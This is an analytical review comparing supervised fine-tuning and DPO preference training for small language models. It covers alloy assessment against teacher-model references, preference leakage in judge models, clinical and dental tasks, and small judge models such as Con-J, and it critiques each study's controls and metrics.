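In their ablation, Yu and colleagues test the two largest students, Hunyuan-7B and Qwen3-8B, after each phase. The results below are in that order.

| Stage | Mean absolute error | R² | Three runs within 5 points | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.77 / 18.26 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 2% / 1% | 28% / 30% |
| SFT | 9.13 / 8.29 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 36% / 40% | 71% / 75% |
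| SFT, then DPO | 5.76 / 5.67 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 31% / 33% | 86% / 88% |
| SFT, then DPO, short answers | 6.16 / 5.96 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 5% / 10% | – |

SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total fall in error. DPO then removes roughly a third of the remaining error, which is a lot given that it could move the parameters only around a hundredth as far as SFT. Perhaps the models' scores after SFT were systematically off, for example a few points too high for most alloys, so that a small adjustment corrected many of them at once. The average signed error before and after DPO would show whether this happened.

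DPO had mixed effects on the models' repeatability. The share of cases with all three scores within 5 points fell from 35.67% to 31.00% for Hunyuan and from 40.00% to 32.67% for Qwen. The average spread between runs barely changed, and alpha rose by 0.02 in both models. This probably means that both near-identical scores and very large gaps became less common. Large gaps weigh heavily in alpha because it squares the differences.

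Short answers, meant for the first pass over a large pool of candidates, are almost as accurate as long ones but much less repeatable. The accuracy figures are based on averages of three runs. If a laboratory ran Hunyuan-7B only once per alloy, the published spread suggests that the root-mean-square error would rise from 7.8 to about 8.7 with long answers, and from 8.7 to about 11 with short ones. Averaging three short answers is probably more efficient than using one long answer, since the three together may still be shorter.

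### What the quiz can show

The quiz has 120 questions with four options each, 20 per property. The untrained models scored 28% and 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance. The trained models scored 86% and 88%, so they may have learned the rules and not just the scores. GPT-5 scored 66% without being given the rules, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60%.

However, Yu and colleagues describe the quiz as "aligned one-to-one" with the questions used in SFT. If each test question is a rewording of a training question, a high mark shows that the model remembers its training material. The model needs to remember a threshold to apply it, but the mark doesn't show that it can apply the rule to a new alloy. Beating GPT-5 would also mean little, because GPT-5 was not given the same training. GPT-5 may also have scored 66% because some of the quiz's answers depend on thresholds specific to this rule library,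 or because some are wrong.

The rise during DPO is harder to dismiss. Hunyuan answered 18 more questions correctly after DPO, and Qwen 15 more, although the DPO data consisted of alloy assessments, not quiz questions. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that preference pairs strengthen correct knowledge. Alternatively, SFT may already have stored the rules and DPO may have made them easier to retrieve. Training on several thousand additional informed judgements, each applying the rules, might also have had the same effect without any rejected answers.

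The ablation doesn't separate these explanations, because DPO brought in new material as well as a new loss. Many of its 6,000 cases were new candidates with new informed judgements. The ablation lacks a run that continues SFT on the same chosen answers without the blind guesses, a comparison that researchers have made on clinical tasks. The number of added cases is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since 6,000 cases add only 13% to the assessments used in SFT. But the pipeline picked some of them because they were difficult for the student model, and extra training on difficult cases could help a good deal under either loss.

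### Agreement with teachers, and agreement with experiments

"Accuracy" in these results means agreement with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 when both are given the rules. No experiment or metallurgist supplied a reference score. Yu and colleagues call the two models teachers, so the models that set the reference scores probably also wrote the judgements used to train the student models. If the teachers misread a descriptor, as may have happened with the paired sigma-forming element content, a student that copied the mistake would be scored as more accurate.

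The comparison with large models has a related problem, because the large models were not given the rules that defined the right answer. GPT-5 rose from 0.38 to 0.86 on the corrosion case when it had them. Yu and colleagues could not fairly score GPT-5 with the rules, since its answers make up half of the reference, but they could have given the rules to Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. That would have taken about 2,700 calls and shown how much of the students' lead comes from training and how much from withholding a page of rules. The claim of near-parity with models given the rules therefore rests only on repeatability. On that measure, trained Qwen3-8B matches DeepSeek-R1 with the rules, and comes close to GPT-5 on alpha but not on the share of near-identical scores.

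Other materials research suggests that small fine-tuned models can beat large models without fine-tuning even when the reference answers come from outside sources. In *Closed-Loop Workflow of High-Entropy Materials Discovery*, Yoon, Gu and Kim fine-tuned three open-weight models of 14 to 20 billion parameters to predict whether an inorganic composition can be made. Their data covered 321,083 compositions, including 2,560 high-entropy materials that others had synthesised, and they used no preference pairs. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of makeable materials a model accepts and the share of unmakeable ones it rejects. All three models reached about 0.96. GPT-5.1 accepted 79% of the makeable materials but rejected only 31% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

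These results depend on another model's judgement more than they appear to. Laboratories rarely publish failures, so Yoon and colleagues used another model to pick compositions that were unlikely to be makeable as the negatives. For high-entropy materials, they report only the share of synthesised materials that each model accepted, which was between 93% and 97%. A model that accepted every recipe with many elements would score 100%. They also asked the commercial models to answer with a single letter, with no examples and no room to reason, so those models' poor scores partly reflect a badly placed threshold.

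*Mat-Pref* uses physics calculations of crystal properties as a cleaner reference. Its 10,837 questions are about replacing one element with another in known structures. Four models of 70 to 671 billion parameters answered 33–54% of them correctly without further training, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning brought Qwen3-8B to roughly 65%. A small model's win over much larger ones therefore need not be an artefact of imitating a teacher, and it need not depend on preference pairs.

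One could test MaterEval in a similar way without making a new alloy. In *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction*, Park and Walsh (2026) trained a model only on materials reported up to a cut-off year (2015, 2018 or 2020), then tested whether it could identify compositions reported later. For alloys, one could build the rule library from papers up to 2020 and score the trained model on phases and strengths that laboratories measured afterwards. The test would be imperfect because Qwen3's pretraining data may include the later papers, but it would penalise a student model for repeating its teacher's mistakes.

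### Preference leakage

A language model tends to grade a student model generously when the student was trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained separate students on each set of answers, and asked the three large models to compare the students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score averages this excess over the two judges in a pair.

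The score was 23.6% for 7-billion-parameter students of GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and almost zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends heavily on the models used. It was largest for the smallest students. Judges from the same family as the teacher also showed some bias, 8.9% for closely related versions and 2.8% for older ones. The judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance, but when another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini roughly halved. Li and colleagues conclude that students pick up a teacher's style and formatting, and that judges reward these without detecting them.

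Leakage of this kind can't inflate MaterEval's accuracy figures, because a program scores the students by extracting a number and comparing it with another, and no judge model evaluates their reasoning. The students can still inherit their teachers' assessments of particular alloys, which rewriting would not remove.

DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that a model's agreement with the reference depends more on having the rules than on being related to a model that produced the reference scores. Half of the reference consists of DeepSeek-R1's own scores, but without the rules its scores were further from the reference than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. If the reference mainly reflected a model's own scoring tendencies, DeepSeek-R1 should have had an advantage.

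Leakage would become a risk again if someone replaced the numerical comparison with a judge that reads the assessments, a natural next step for checking the quality of the reasoning. Li and colleagues measured a leakage score of only 5.2% after DPO, but that result may not apply to MaterEval. In their DPO runs, the student wrote both answers and the large model only chose between them. MaterEval's teachers wrote the text of every pair, and its students had already gone through SFT on teacher text, the method with the 23.6% score.

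A judge model can favour candidates from its own model family even when no training links it to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open-weight models. For the same candidate, the judge from its own family gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Much of this seems to come from familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict. A judge for MaterEval's reasoning should therefore come from outside the families of both its teachers and its students.

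### Could the small model simply read the rules?

Yu and colleagues did not test an obvious alternative, which is to put the rules in a small model's prompt. They reject it by arguing that small models with a knowledge base struggle to combine sources and weigh conflicting evidence. Pandey's experiments, in which small models often failed to use a passage containing the answer, seem to support them. But those passages came from an encyclopaedia, so the results are weak evidence about how well small models use a sheet of instructions.

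In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2026) tested text written for small models to follow. They grouped training questions into clusters of about three and had GPT-5 write an instruction for each cluster, containing background knowledge, a procedure and common mistakes. Five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, with no further training, then received the five instructions closest to each new question. The instructions raised the models' average accuracy on medical board exam questions from 64.3% to 74.9%, while textbook passages raised it to 68.1%. Five instructions chosen at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the content of the instructions matters.

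Most of the improvement came from the background knowledge. When a model got a medical question wrong five times out of five, letting it reason longer or vote over several attempts fixed fewer than 7% of these failures, but giving it the relevant facts fixed 20%. Alkiek and colleagues also had GPT-5 check the retrieved texts for misleading content. It flagged the passages as likely to lead a reader towards a wrong answer for 22% of the questions, and the instructions for 9%. Small models can evidently use knowledge in their prompts if someone has selected and organised it for the task, and MaterEval's rule library already has that form.

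Still, the instructions closed only 35% of the gap to GPT-5 in medicine and 9% in law. MaterEval's students improved far more, but the results are only loosely comparable because the medical exam has its own answer key, while MaterEval's reference comes from the teachers. Five instructions also add about 1,400 words to every prompt. For alloys, this would add less computation than the length suggests, since the rules for one property are the same for every candidate and a server can process them once and reuse the result. The laboratory can also change a rule by editing a line of text instead of retraining the model.

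Putting rules in the prompt would probably produce part of MaterEval's gain. Training is likely to remain better when the model must weigh several criteria consistently, because a list of rules rarely includes a weight for each one.

### Absorbing a rulebook without preference pairs

A developer can also train a small model on rule-based reasoning without the blind guesses. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this on three tasks: deciding whether a contract supports a statement, whether a conference accepted a paper, and whether a hospital readmitted a patient. A larger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a rulebook from labelled examples. It then explained its decision on each training case with the rulebook in its prompt, in up to four attempts, and the pipeline kept the first explanation that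 reached the correct label. SFT on these explanations taught Qwen3-4B to decide without seeing the rulebook.

After SFT, the student outperformed its teacher, GPT-4.1 mini with the rulebook, on all three tasks, with macro-F1 scores of 0.817, 0.821 and 0.620 against 0.790, 0.795 and 0.597. This was possible because the labels did not come from the teacher, so the pipeline could discard the teacher's mistakes. MaterEval has no such filter, and its scoring could not show that a student had outperformed its teachers.

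To measure what the rules contribute, Zhou and colleagues also had the teacher write its explanations without the rulebook. The student's macro-F1 fell by about 2 points on contracts and papers and by 5 on readmissions. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the student for correct labels, later raised the full system's scores to 0.851, 0.825 and 0.652. But a version of Qwen3-4B trained on the labels alone reached 0.847, 0.825 and 0.630. On two of the three tasks, then, the full system gave much better explanations but scored hardly any higher.

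They also put rules in the 4-billion-parameter model's own prompt, which raised macro-F1 on readmissions but lowered it on the other two tasks. The small model had also served as the classifier while that rulebook was being built, so the result doesn't show how well the model would follow a good rulebook.

The success of training on labels alone suggests another control that MaterEval lacks, a conventional regression model. MaterEval's input is mostly a short list of numbers and its main output is a single number, so anyone could fit such a model to the 7,912 teacher scores for each property and run it on a laptop. In Zhang and Tsuda (2026), *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models*, retrieving similar known materials cut a language model's error in predicting formation energy by 56%, but a specialised model's error was still only about a ninth of the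 reduced error. The language model did better on several tasks that involve synthesis steps or processing conditions, so it is hard to guess which kind of model would assess alloys better. A regression model would give no reasons for its scores, but if it also reached an R² of 0.90, the case for using a language model in the first screening pass would be weak.

### The case for copying the teacher

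Yu and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. If a large model with the rules in its prompt is too expensive to call for every candidate, a laboratory needs a cheap copy, and agreement with the original is the right measure of that copy. On this view, the large models without the rules are a fair comparison, because they show what happens when a user drops the knowledge base to save money.

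This defence works for the error of 5.7 points, which is small enough for a first screening pass. It leaves open whether the original is worth copying, and the earlier alloy that the same group made on GPT-4-Turbo's recommendation is weak evidence that it is. The defence also makes cost part of the claim, so comparisons with cheaper methods matter more. A small model given the rules, or a regression model that uses no text, might copy the original equally well with less effort.

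The large models in the comparison have all been superseded, and newer models can change such results quickly. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, most commercial models were near chance, but Gemini 3 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 with no training on the task. Rerunning MaterEval's comparison with current models would show whether they need the rules less than GPT-5 did, but not whether they judge alloys better, because a model with better judgement than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would lose points each time it disagreed with them.

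## Clinical tasks: what the preference step adds to supervised training

Clinical experiments allow a cleaner comparison of SFT and DPO than the alloy results do, because both steps can use the same good answers. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight models Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on four kinds of clinical task, with fewer than 5,000 training examples for each. They ran SFT on the good answers, then ran DPO on the best resulting model, using the same good answers paired with bad ones. Unlike in MaterEval, the DPO step added no new cases, so any gain has to come from the rejected answers, the different loss or the additional training.

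| Task | Training examples | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a urinary tract infection (UTI) from white cells in the urine without symptoms | 300 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | Physicians' labels |
| Sort patients' messages by urgency, and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply | 1,300 | One physician's label | The other label | The same physician's labels |
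| Answer medical board questions without seeing the options | 4,095 | Official answer | A random wrong option | Two physicians, with a third for disagreements |
| Summarise a discharge note in 2–3 sentences | 4,500 | GPT-4's summary | Llama2-7B's summary | GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The results below are in the order untrained, SFT, DPO.

| Task | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Board questions, correct | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
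| Summaries, rating | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Triage by provider, F1 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Triage by urgency, F1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |
| UTI, F1 | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |

The board questions provide the best evidence that DPO helps. After DPO, each model answered about 30 more of the 410 questions correctly than after SFT alone. That is more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.003 and 0.004), and the two grading physicians agreed on 97% of the answers. The earlier gains from SFT may have come more from learning the answer format than from learning medicine, since Llama3's score of 7% before SFT is oddly low compared with Mistral's 22%, and a few thousand short answers can't teach much medicine. Even after both steps, the models got most of the questions wrong.

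The summaries provide the weakest evidence. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and then graded the student models trained on them, a setup in which Li and colleagues found preference leakage. No physician graded the summaries, so the gains of 0.10 and 0.13 from DPO may partly reflect GPT-4's bias toward its own style.

### A closer look at the triage scores

The paper gives two different scores for Mistral on provider triage after SFT, 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results. The correct figure is almost certainly 0.52. An earlier version, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), lists the share of each kind of message that the models sorted correctly. After SFT, Mistral recognised 25% of the messages for physicians and 95% of those for medical assistants. Untrained Llama3 did better on both, with 30% and 99%, and its F1 was 0.55, so Mistral's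 must be lower than 0.55. The 0.58 is Llama3's score after SFT, and was probably given for Mistral by mistake.

These percentages reproduce all six provider F1 scores to within about 0.01 if F1 refers to messages for medical assistants and about 70% of the test messages were for physicians. In that case, the SFT models sorted only 54% (Llama3) and 46% (Mistral) of the messages correctly, whereas always answering "physician" would have been correct for 70%. DPO raised accuracy to about 81% for Llama3 and 72% for Mistral.

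SFT had therefore largely failed on this task before DPO began, so DPO's largest gain came on the task with the weakest baseline. If the training messages had a similar mix, the models had not even learned that most messages go to a physician. The highest SFT learning rate Savage and colleagues tried was 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in MaterEval. A higher rate might have closed much of the gap without any preference pairs.

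DPO mostly changed which answer Llama3 gave in borderline cases. The share of physicians' messages it classified correctly rose from 34% to 80%, but the share for assistants' messages fell from 99% to 84%. A standard measure called d′ shows how well a classifier tells two groups apart, regardless of where it draws the line between them. Llama3's d′ was about 1.9 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO, so DPO had only moved the line. Mistral's d′ rose from 1.0 to 1.6, so it became better at telling the two groups apart. Llama3's first value is rough because the 99% is based on only about 60 messages.

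The urgency triage results look mixed for a similar reason. The F1 scores fit those for non-urgent messages, with about 17% of messages urgent. With DPO, Llama3's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91, but the share of urgent messages it caught fell from 76% to 63%. Mistral's F1 fell slightly, but the share it caught rose from 64% to 76%. A clinic would probably prefer Mistral's result, since missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. However, the test set has only about 34 urgent messages, so each change in the share caught amounts to roughly four messages.

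### Does contrast teach complex patterns?

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, whereas DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns by contrasting good and bad answers. This would explain why DPO helped with triage, board questions and summaries but not with UTIs. However, the UTI task can't test this idea, because SFT had already brought both models to 0.97 or higher, leaving DPO almost no room to improve them.

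The triage results don't fit the explanation well either. With only two possible labels, the rejected label follows automatically from the chosen one, so the pair contains no information that SFT lacked. The two losses are also nearly the same. Let d be the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, and d_ref the same difference in the reference model. If the model gives almost all its probability to these two labels, then

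L_SFT = −log σ(d), and L_DPO = −log σ( β (d − d_ref) ).

Both losses push d upwards. SFT almost stops pushing on an example once the right label has a probability of 99%. DPO gives every pair the same starting weight of 0.5, including pairs the model already gets right. At β = 0.1, that weight falls only to 0.27 once the odds of the right label have grown 22,000-fold. On a two-label task, DPO therefore resembles a second round of supervised training that takes longer to level off.

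Preference training (DPO) adds very little when the supervised training (SFT) before it was thorough. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They used 283,011 training examples and made preference pairs by matching each right label with the wrong one. SFT alone reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. The gain of 0.18 points over SFT alone is about 73 of 40,430 question pairs. It may be noise, because they ran each setup once and picked the best checkpoint on the same data they report. By comparison, ten times as much training data had raised accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%.

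Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found much the same with *MedLLM*, a medical model of 100 million parameters. They paired the correct answer to each exam question with each incorrect one. DPO widened the gap in probability between right and wrong answers, but accuracy changed little. On one exam dataset, the loss on unseen pairs fell only from 0.693, where DPO always starts, to 0.661. They conclude that at this size DPO refines distinctions a model can already make and does not create knowledge. Both models are far smaller than Llama3-8B, which has more stored knowledge for a preference step to bring out.

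The contrast explanation is more plausible for the board questions, because the rejected answer is a wrong option that an exam writer designed to look tempting, and it adds information that the official answer alone lacks. Extra training is a less likely cause, because Savage and colleagues set the length of SFT at the point where validation error levelled off. However, they tried up to twelve combinations of learning rate and β for DPO and four learning rates for SFT, so DPO had more chances to find a good setting. One could test the contrast explanation by repeating the DPO run with wrong answers taken from unrelated questions. If the gain remained, it would have little to do with learning fine distinctions.

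*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of contrast, by comparing DPO on Qwen3-8B with SFT on the chosen responses alone. Both were meant to teach the model to respond to a reluctant counselling client with understanding while still pursuing the goal of the session. Against the untrained model, SFT won 52% of comparisons on attunement to the client, and the best DPO version won 61%. The uncertainty ranges overlap (44–60% and 56–65%), but the difference suggests some benefit from contrast. Both versions became worse at pursuing the goal, winning 35% and 40% of those comparisons. Adding an instruction to the untrained model's prompt worked better than either kind of training on both measures, winning 81% on attunement and 45% on the goal, which is a good reason to try an instruction before building preference pairs.

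The 2024 version of Savage and colleagues' clinical comparison includes a fifth task, found in no other version, that bears on MaterEval. The models read three laboratory values and chose among three causes of low blood sodium. The 1,200 cases differed only in their numbers. Both untrained models had an F1 of 0.18. After SFT, Llama3 scored 0.18 and Mistral 0.16. DPO brought Llama3 to 0.27, a difference well within chance, and left Mistral at 0.16. If the score averages over the three diagnoses, always giving the same one would score 0.17. Neither method taught the models a rule based on a few numbers, even with 700 training examples. Alloy rules are often numerical too, but MaterEval's training answers spell out the reasoning, while these contained only a diagnosis.

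All the medical pairs above rely on a label, an answer key or a stronger model. Pairs built from clinicians' overall preferences would be riskier. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated answers on specific criteria, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. They found that the clinicians' preferences were a poor guide to safety. A small model trained on such preferences could learn to write answers clinicians like and still give dangerous advice.

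### Dental notes: four gains and a collapse

DPO can also correct a model that SFT has made overeager. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) trained models to find 19 kinds of information in dental notes, such as medications, allergies and the stage of gum disease. Dentists annotated 200 notes for training and 1,000 for testing. After SFT, Chuang and colleagues collected each model's mistakes on the training notes and paired each mistake, as the rejected answer, with the dentists' annotation, as the chosen answer. They ran DPO only on the five models that had done reasonably well after SFT.

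| Model | F1: untrained, SFT, DPO | Precision: SFT, DPO | Recall: SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.780, 0.730, 0.864 | 0.616, 0.948 | 0.895, 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620, 0.759, 0.806 | 0.694, 0.948 | 0.838, 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.723, 0.674, 0.800 | 0.571, 0.925 | 0.823, 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.429, 0.666, 0.714 | 0.631, 0.799 | 0.706, 0.646 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.624, 0.604, 0.020 | 0.575, 0.910 | 0.637, 0.010 |

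Part of DPO's gain came from repairing damage done by SFT, which had left both Qwen models worse than before training. The SFT data contained three sentences without the target information for every sentence with it, whereas in some real notes the ratio was about 167 to 1. Models trained on that mix therefore reported finding the information too often, and DPO made them less likely to do so. Only OLMo kept most of the recall it had gained through SFT, although Chuang and colleagues write that DPO largely preserved that gain. Qwen2.5-14B kept about a quarter of its gain, and Llama and Qwen2.5-7B finished with slightly lower recall than before any training.

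Gemma almost stopped extracting items. It found about 60 of the 6,013 in the test notes, and most of what it extracted was correct. Chuang and colleagues don't establish why, but they suggest a poor match between the model, the preference data and the training settings, which were the same for every model.

In the table, precision rose and recall fell in all five models, so gemma may have gone much further in the same direction. If most of the SFT model's mistakes were false finds, most pairs would favour the answer that extracts less, and gemma could have learned to extract too little, just as Geng and colleagues' model overdid its headings. Counting how many of gemma's pairs favoured the shorter answer would be a simple check. Stopping earlier or raising β might have prevented the collapse, but balancing the pairs between false finds and missed items would be safer.

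The experiment has no run that continues SFT on the corrected mistakes, so it can't show whether the rejected answers were necessary. A more realistic share of empty sentences in the SFT dataset might also have removed much of the problem that DPO later solved, particularly for the two Qwen models.

### The cost of the extra step

On the UTI task, Savage and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 SFT steps and 50 minutes for 1,000 DPO steps. For summaries, SFT took 50 minutes and DPO took 160. They report that DPO took two to three times as long as SFT overall in the abstract, but two to four times as long in the text.

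A ratio in this range is expected, given the computation DPO requires. If computing an answer's probability, which takes one pass through the model, counts as 1 unit, then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 2 more, so SFT takes about 3 units per example. DPO does this for two answers, which takes 6 units, and also runs both through the reference model, which takes 2 more. The total is 8 units, or about 2.7 times as much as SFT. Computing the reference probabilities once and storing them brings the ratio closer to 2 when training makes several passes over the data.

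The 2024 version reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 12 processor-hours, which probably costs much less than the physicians' time for labelling. DPO also doesn't make the finished model slower or more expensive to run. Training cost is a bigger concern for large models. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a single run of Mixtral 8×22B on two processors took 24 hours for SFT and 60 hours for DPO. The DPO step raised the model's agreement with physicians from 0.740 to 0.746, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

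### Comparisons with closed models

Savage and colleagues tested no closed model, so their results show what DPO adds to a small model but not whether it makes the model competitive with closed ones. Croxford and colleagues made that comparison. Seven physicians rated AI-written summaries of patient records on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation, and the models then scored the summaries with the same rubric. The study used 160 summaries for training and 40 for testing.

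Llama 3.1 8B's agreement rose from 0.33 before fine-tuning to 0.36 after SFT and 0.56 after DPO, so DPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The model still scored far below GPT-4o, which reached 0.73 without fine-tuning, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which reached 0.80, or 0.82 with five examples in its prompt.

That improvement is hard to credit to the contrast between chosen and rejected answers alone. SFT used individual physicians' scores, while the chosen answers in DPO were median scores, which are less noisy. The rejected answers were the same medians with every score raised by one point, to discourage leniency. This should have pushed the model's scores down, but they rose from typically two points below the physicians' scores to typically matching them. The published settings also list different sizes for the adapters (the small sets of added parameters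 that training adjusts) used in the two steps, so the DPO run may not have started from the SFT model in the results.

A small model can also overtake a closed one without preference pairs. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to recommend the next step for hospital patients. A larger model wrote a marking scheme for each case from the record of what the care team did next, then graded the answers. Untrained, Qwen3-8B scored 75.3%, already close to GPT-5's 77.8%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.0%, and merging the trained parameters with the original ones raised it to 84.9%, so most of the final lead came from the merge. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and its biggest advantage was in completeness, so a length limit would make the comparison fairer.

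Response length also affected a counselling comparison. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), a Llama3-8B model trained with repeated rounds of DPO won 87% of comparisons with GPT-4o, but 77% when responses had a length constraint.

For grading clinical work, SFT on a few expert-scored cases can be enough. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a larger model than those discussed here, on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. On the most detailed marking scheme, with 19 points, the model's agreement with physicians rose from 46% to 61% after training on 93 responses to two cases. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 30% of responses, Claude Opus 4.6 on 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 68%, while physicians agreed with each other on 67%.

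Much of GPT-5's deficit seems to come from strict marking rather than a lack of medical knowledge. It gave an average of 59% of the available points, while the physicians gave 74%. The closed models saw only the marking scheme, while the trained model had also learned from examples of how these physicians applied it. Buckley and colleagues added scored examples to the untrained Qwen model's prompt, with inconsistent results. They did not try this with the closed models, which might make better use of the examples.

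## Small judge models compared with closed models

Grading other models' answers is a good test of whether a small model can learn judgement, because the output is a judgement. A judge model reads a question with one or two answers and decides which answer is better or whether an answer meets some criterion. Researchers can check its verdicts against labels from human annotators, answer keys and public datasets. A student can therefore score higher than its teacher, which was impossible in MaterEval because the teacher produced the reference scores.

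### Con-J: a model that writes its own pairs

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, trained a judge called Con-J from Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Human annotators had compared two answers to each of about 120,000 text-creation tasks (headlines, poems and the like), 50,000 maths problems and 50,000 coding problems. For each case, the pipeline works as follows:

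1. The model sees the question and both answers and writes eight judgements, each with a short rationale followed by a verdict.
2. A program checks the verdicts against the annotators' label and pairs right judgements with wrong ones, for up to four pairs.
3. The model sees the case again with a hint that names the better answer, and once more with a hint that names the worse one. It writes a rationale for each, which gives one more pair.
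4. DPO trains the model to prefer the right judgement in each pair, without the hints in its prompt.

The hints are for cases where every sample reaches the same verdict. If the model reaches one verdict on a case 90% of the time, all eight samples will agree 43% of the time, leaving no opposing verdict to form a preference pair. In some of these cases, the model is confidently wrong and has the most to learn.

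Ye and colleagues add an SFT term to the loss with a weight of only one millionth. At a typical β of 0.1, the DPO term initially pushes the model towards the chosen text about 50,000 times as strongly, so the training is effectively pure DPO. As in Tian and colleagues' work on factuality, the model writes all the text itself, so it only learns to select among judgements it could already produce.

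The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on the right judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J (DPO with hints) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scoring model, same labels | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

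Con-J beat GPT-4o by 17 points in text creation, 10 in maths and 2 in code. SFT on the right judgements achieved almost none of this. Ye and colleagues argue that right judgements share a lot of wording whichever answer they favour, so SFT mostly teaches the wording. The verdict may also be only one token in a rationale of a hundred, and the model would have written most of the others without training. DPO focuses training on the differences between right and wrong judgements.

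The scoring model in the last row, an ordinary reward model trained only to predict the annotators' choices, came within a point of Con-J in maths and code, though Con-J's 3-point lead in text creation is statistically significant. This makes the written judgements look less important. Most of the improvement came from the labels, and DPO was one of several ways to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them.

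Con-J gives reasons for its verdicts, which a scoring model cannot, but the verdicts are not always based on those reasons. GPT-4o rated rationales from five stages of training, and its ratings showed them becoming more correct but less consistent with the verdicts that followed. In one maths example, Con-J's rationale called both answers accurate, although one contained an arithmetic error, and Con-J then chose the correct answer.

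Training with rationales also made Con-J less susceptible to bias in its training data. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite maths answers so that, in part of the training data, the correct ones had a plainer style than the wrong ones. They then tested Con-J and a version trained to give only verdicts on answers with the styles swapped. Con-J did clearly better once the bias affected more than about a fifth of the training data. The two were about equal on ordinary test cases.

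Human labels contain mistakes too. In one published example, the task was to find the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. Con-J correctly chose the answer 13 July, but it was marked wrong because the dataset labels 12 July as the better answer.

### The same method on other people's labels

Con-J's large lead over GPT-4o nearly disappeared on public benchmarks, whose labels came from other sources. Ye and colleagues trained another version on a public set of 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on four of these benchmarks. It averaged 81.2 across the seven scores they report, compared with 80.1 for GPT-4o. It was well ahead on one benchmark (81.0 against 75.0) and on difficult chat questions (79.6 against 74.3), but behind on ordinary chat (91.3 against 95.3).

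The most likely reason is that the first version had learned its annotators' labelling conventions, the partly unwritten rules they used to decide borderline cases. In one text-creation case, the task is to title a paper on rural revitalisation, and both candidate titles are reasonable. The label records which one these annotators preferred, and GPT-4o had no information about their preferences. This explanation also fits the order of the leads, which were largest for text creation and smallest for code. But the public version also had different training data, so conventions may not explain the whole change.

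### Six yes-or-no criteria

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a single response meets a criterion. They trained a separate adapter for each of six criteria, with only about 400 to 700 labelled responses per criterion. Software could use such a judge to stop a faulty step before an AI agent takes the next one.

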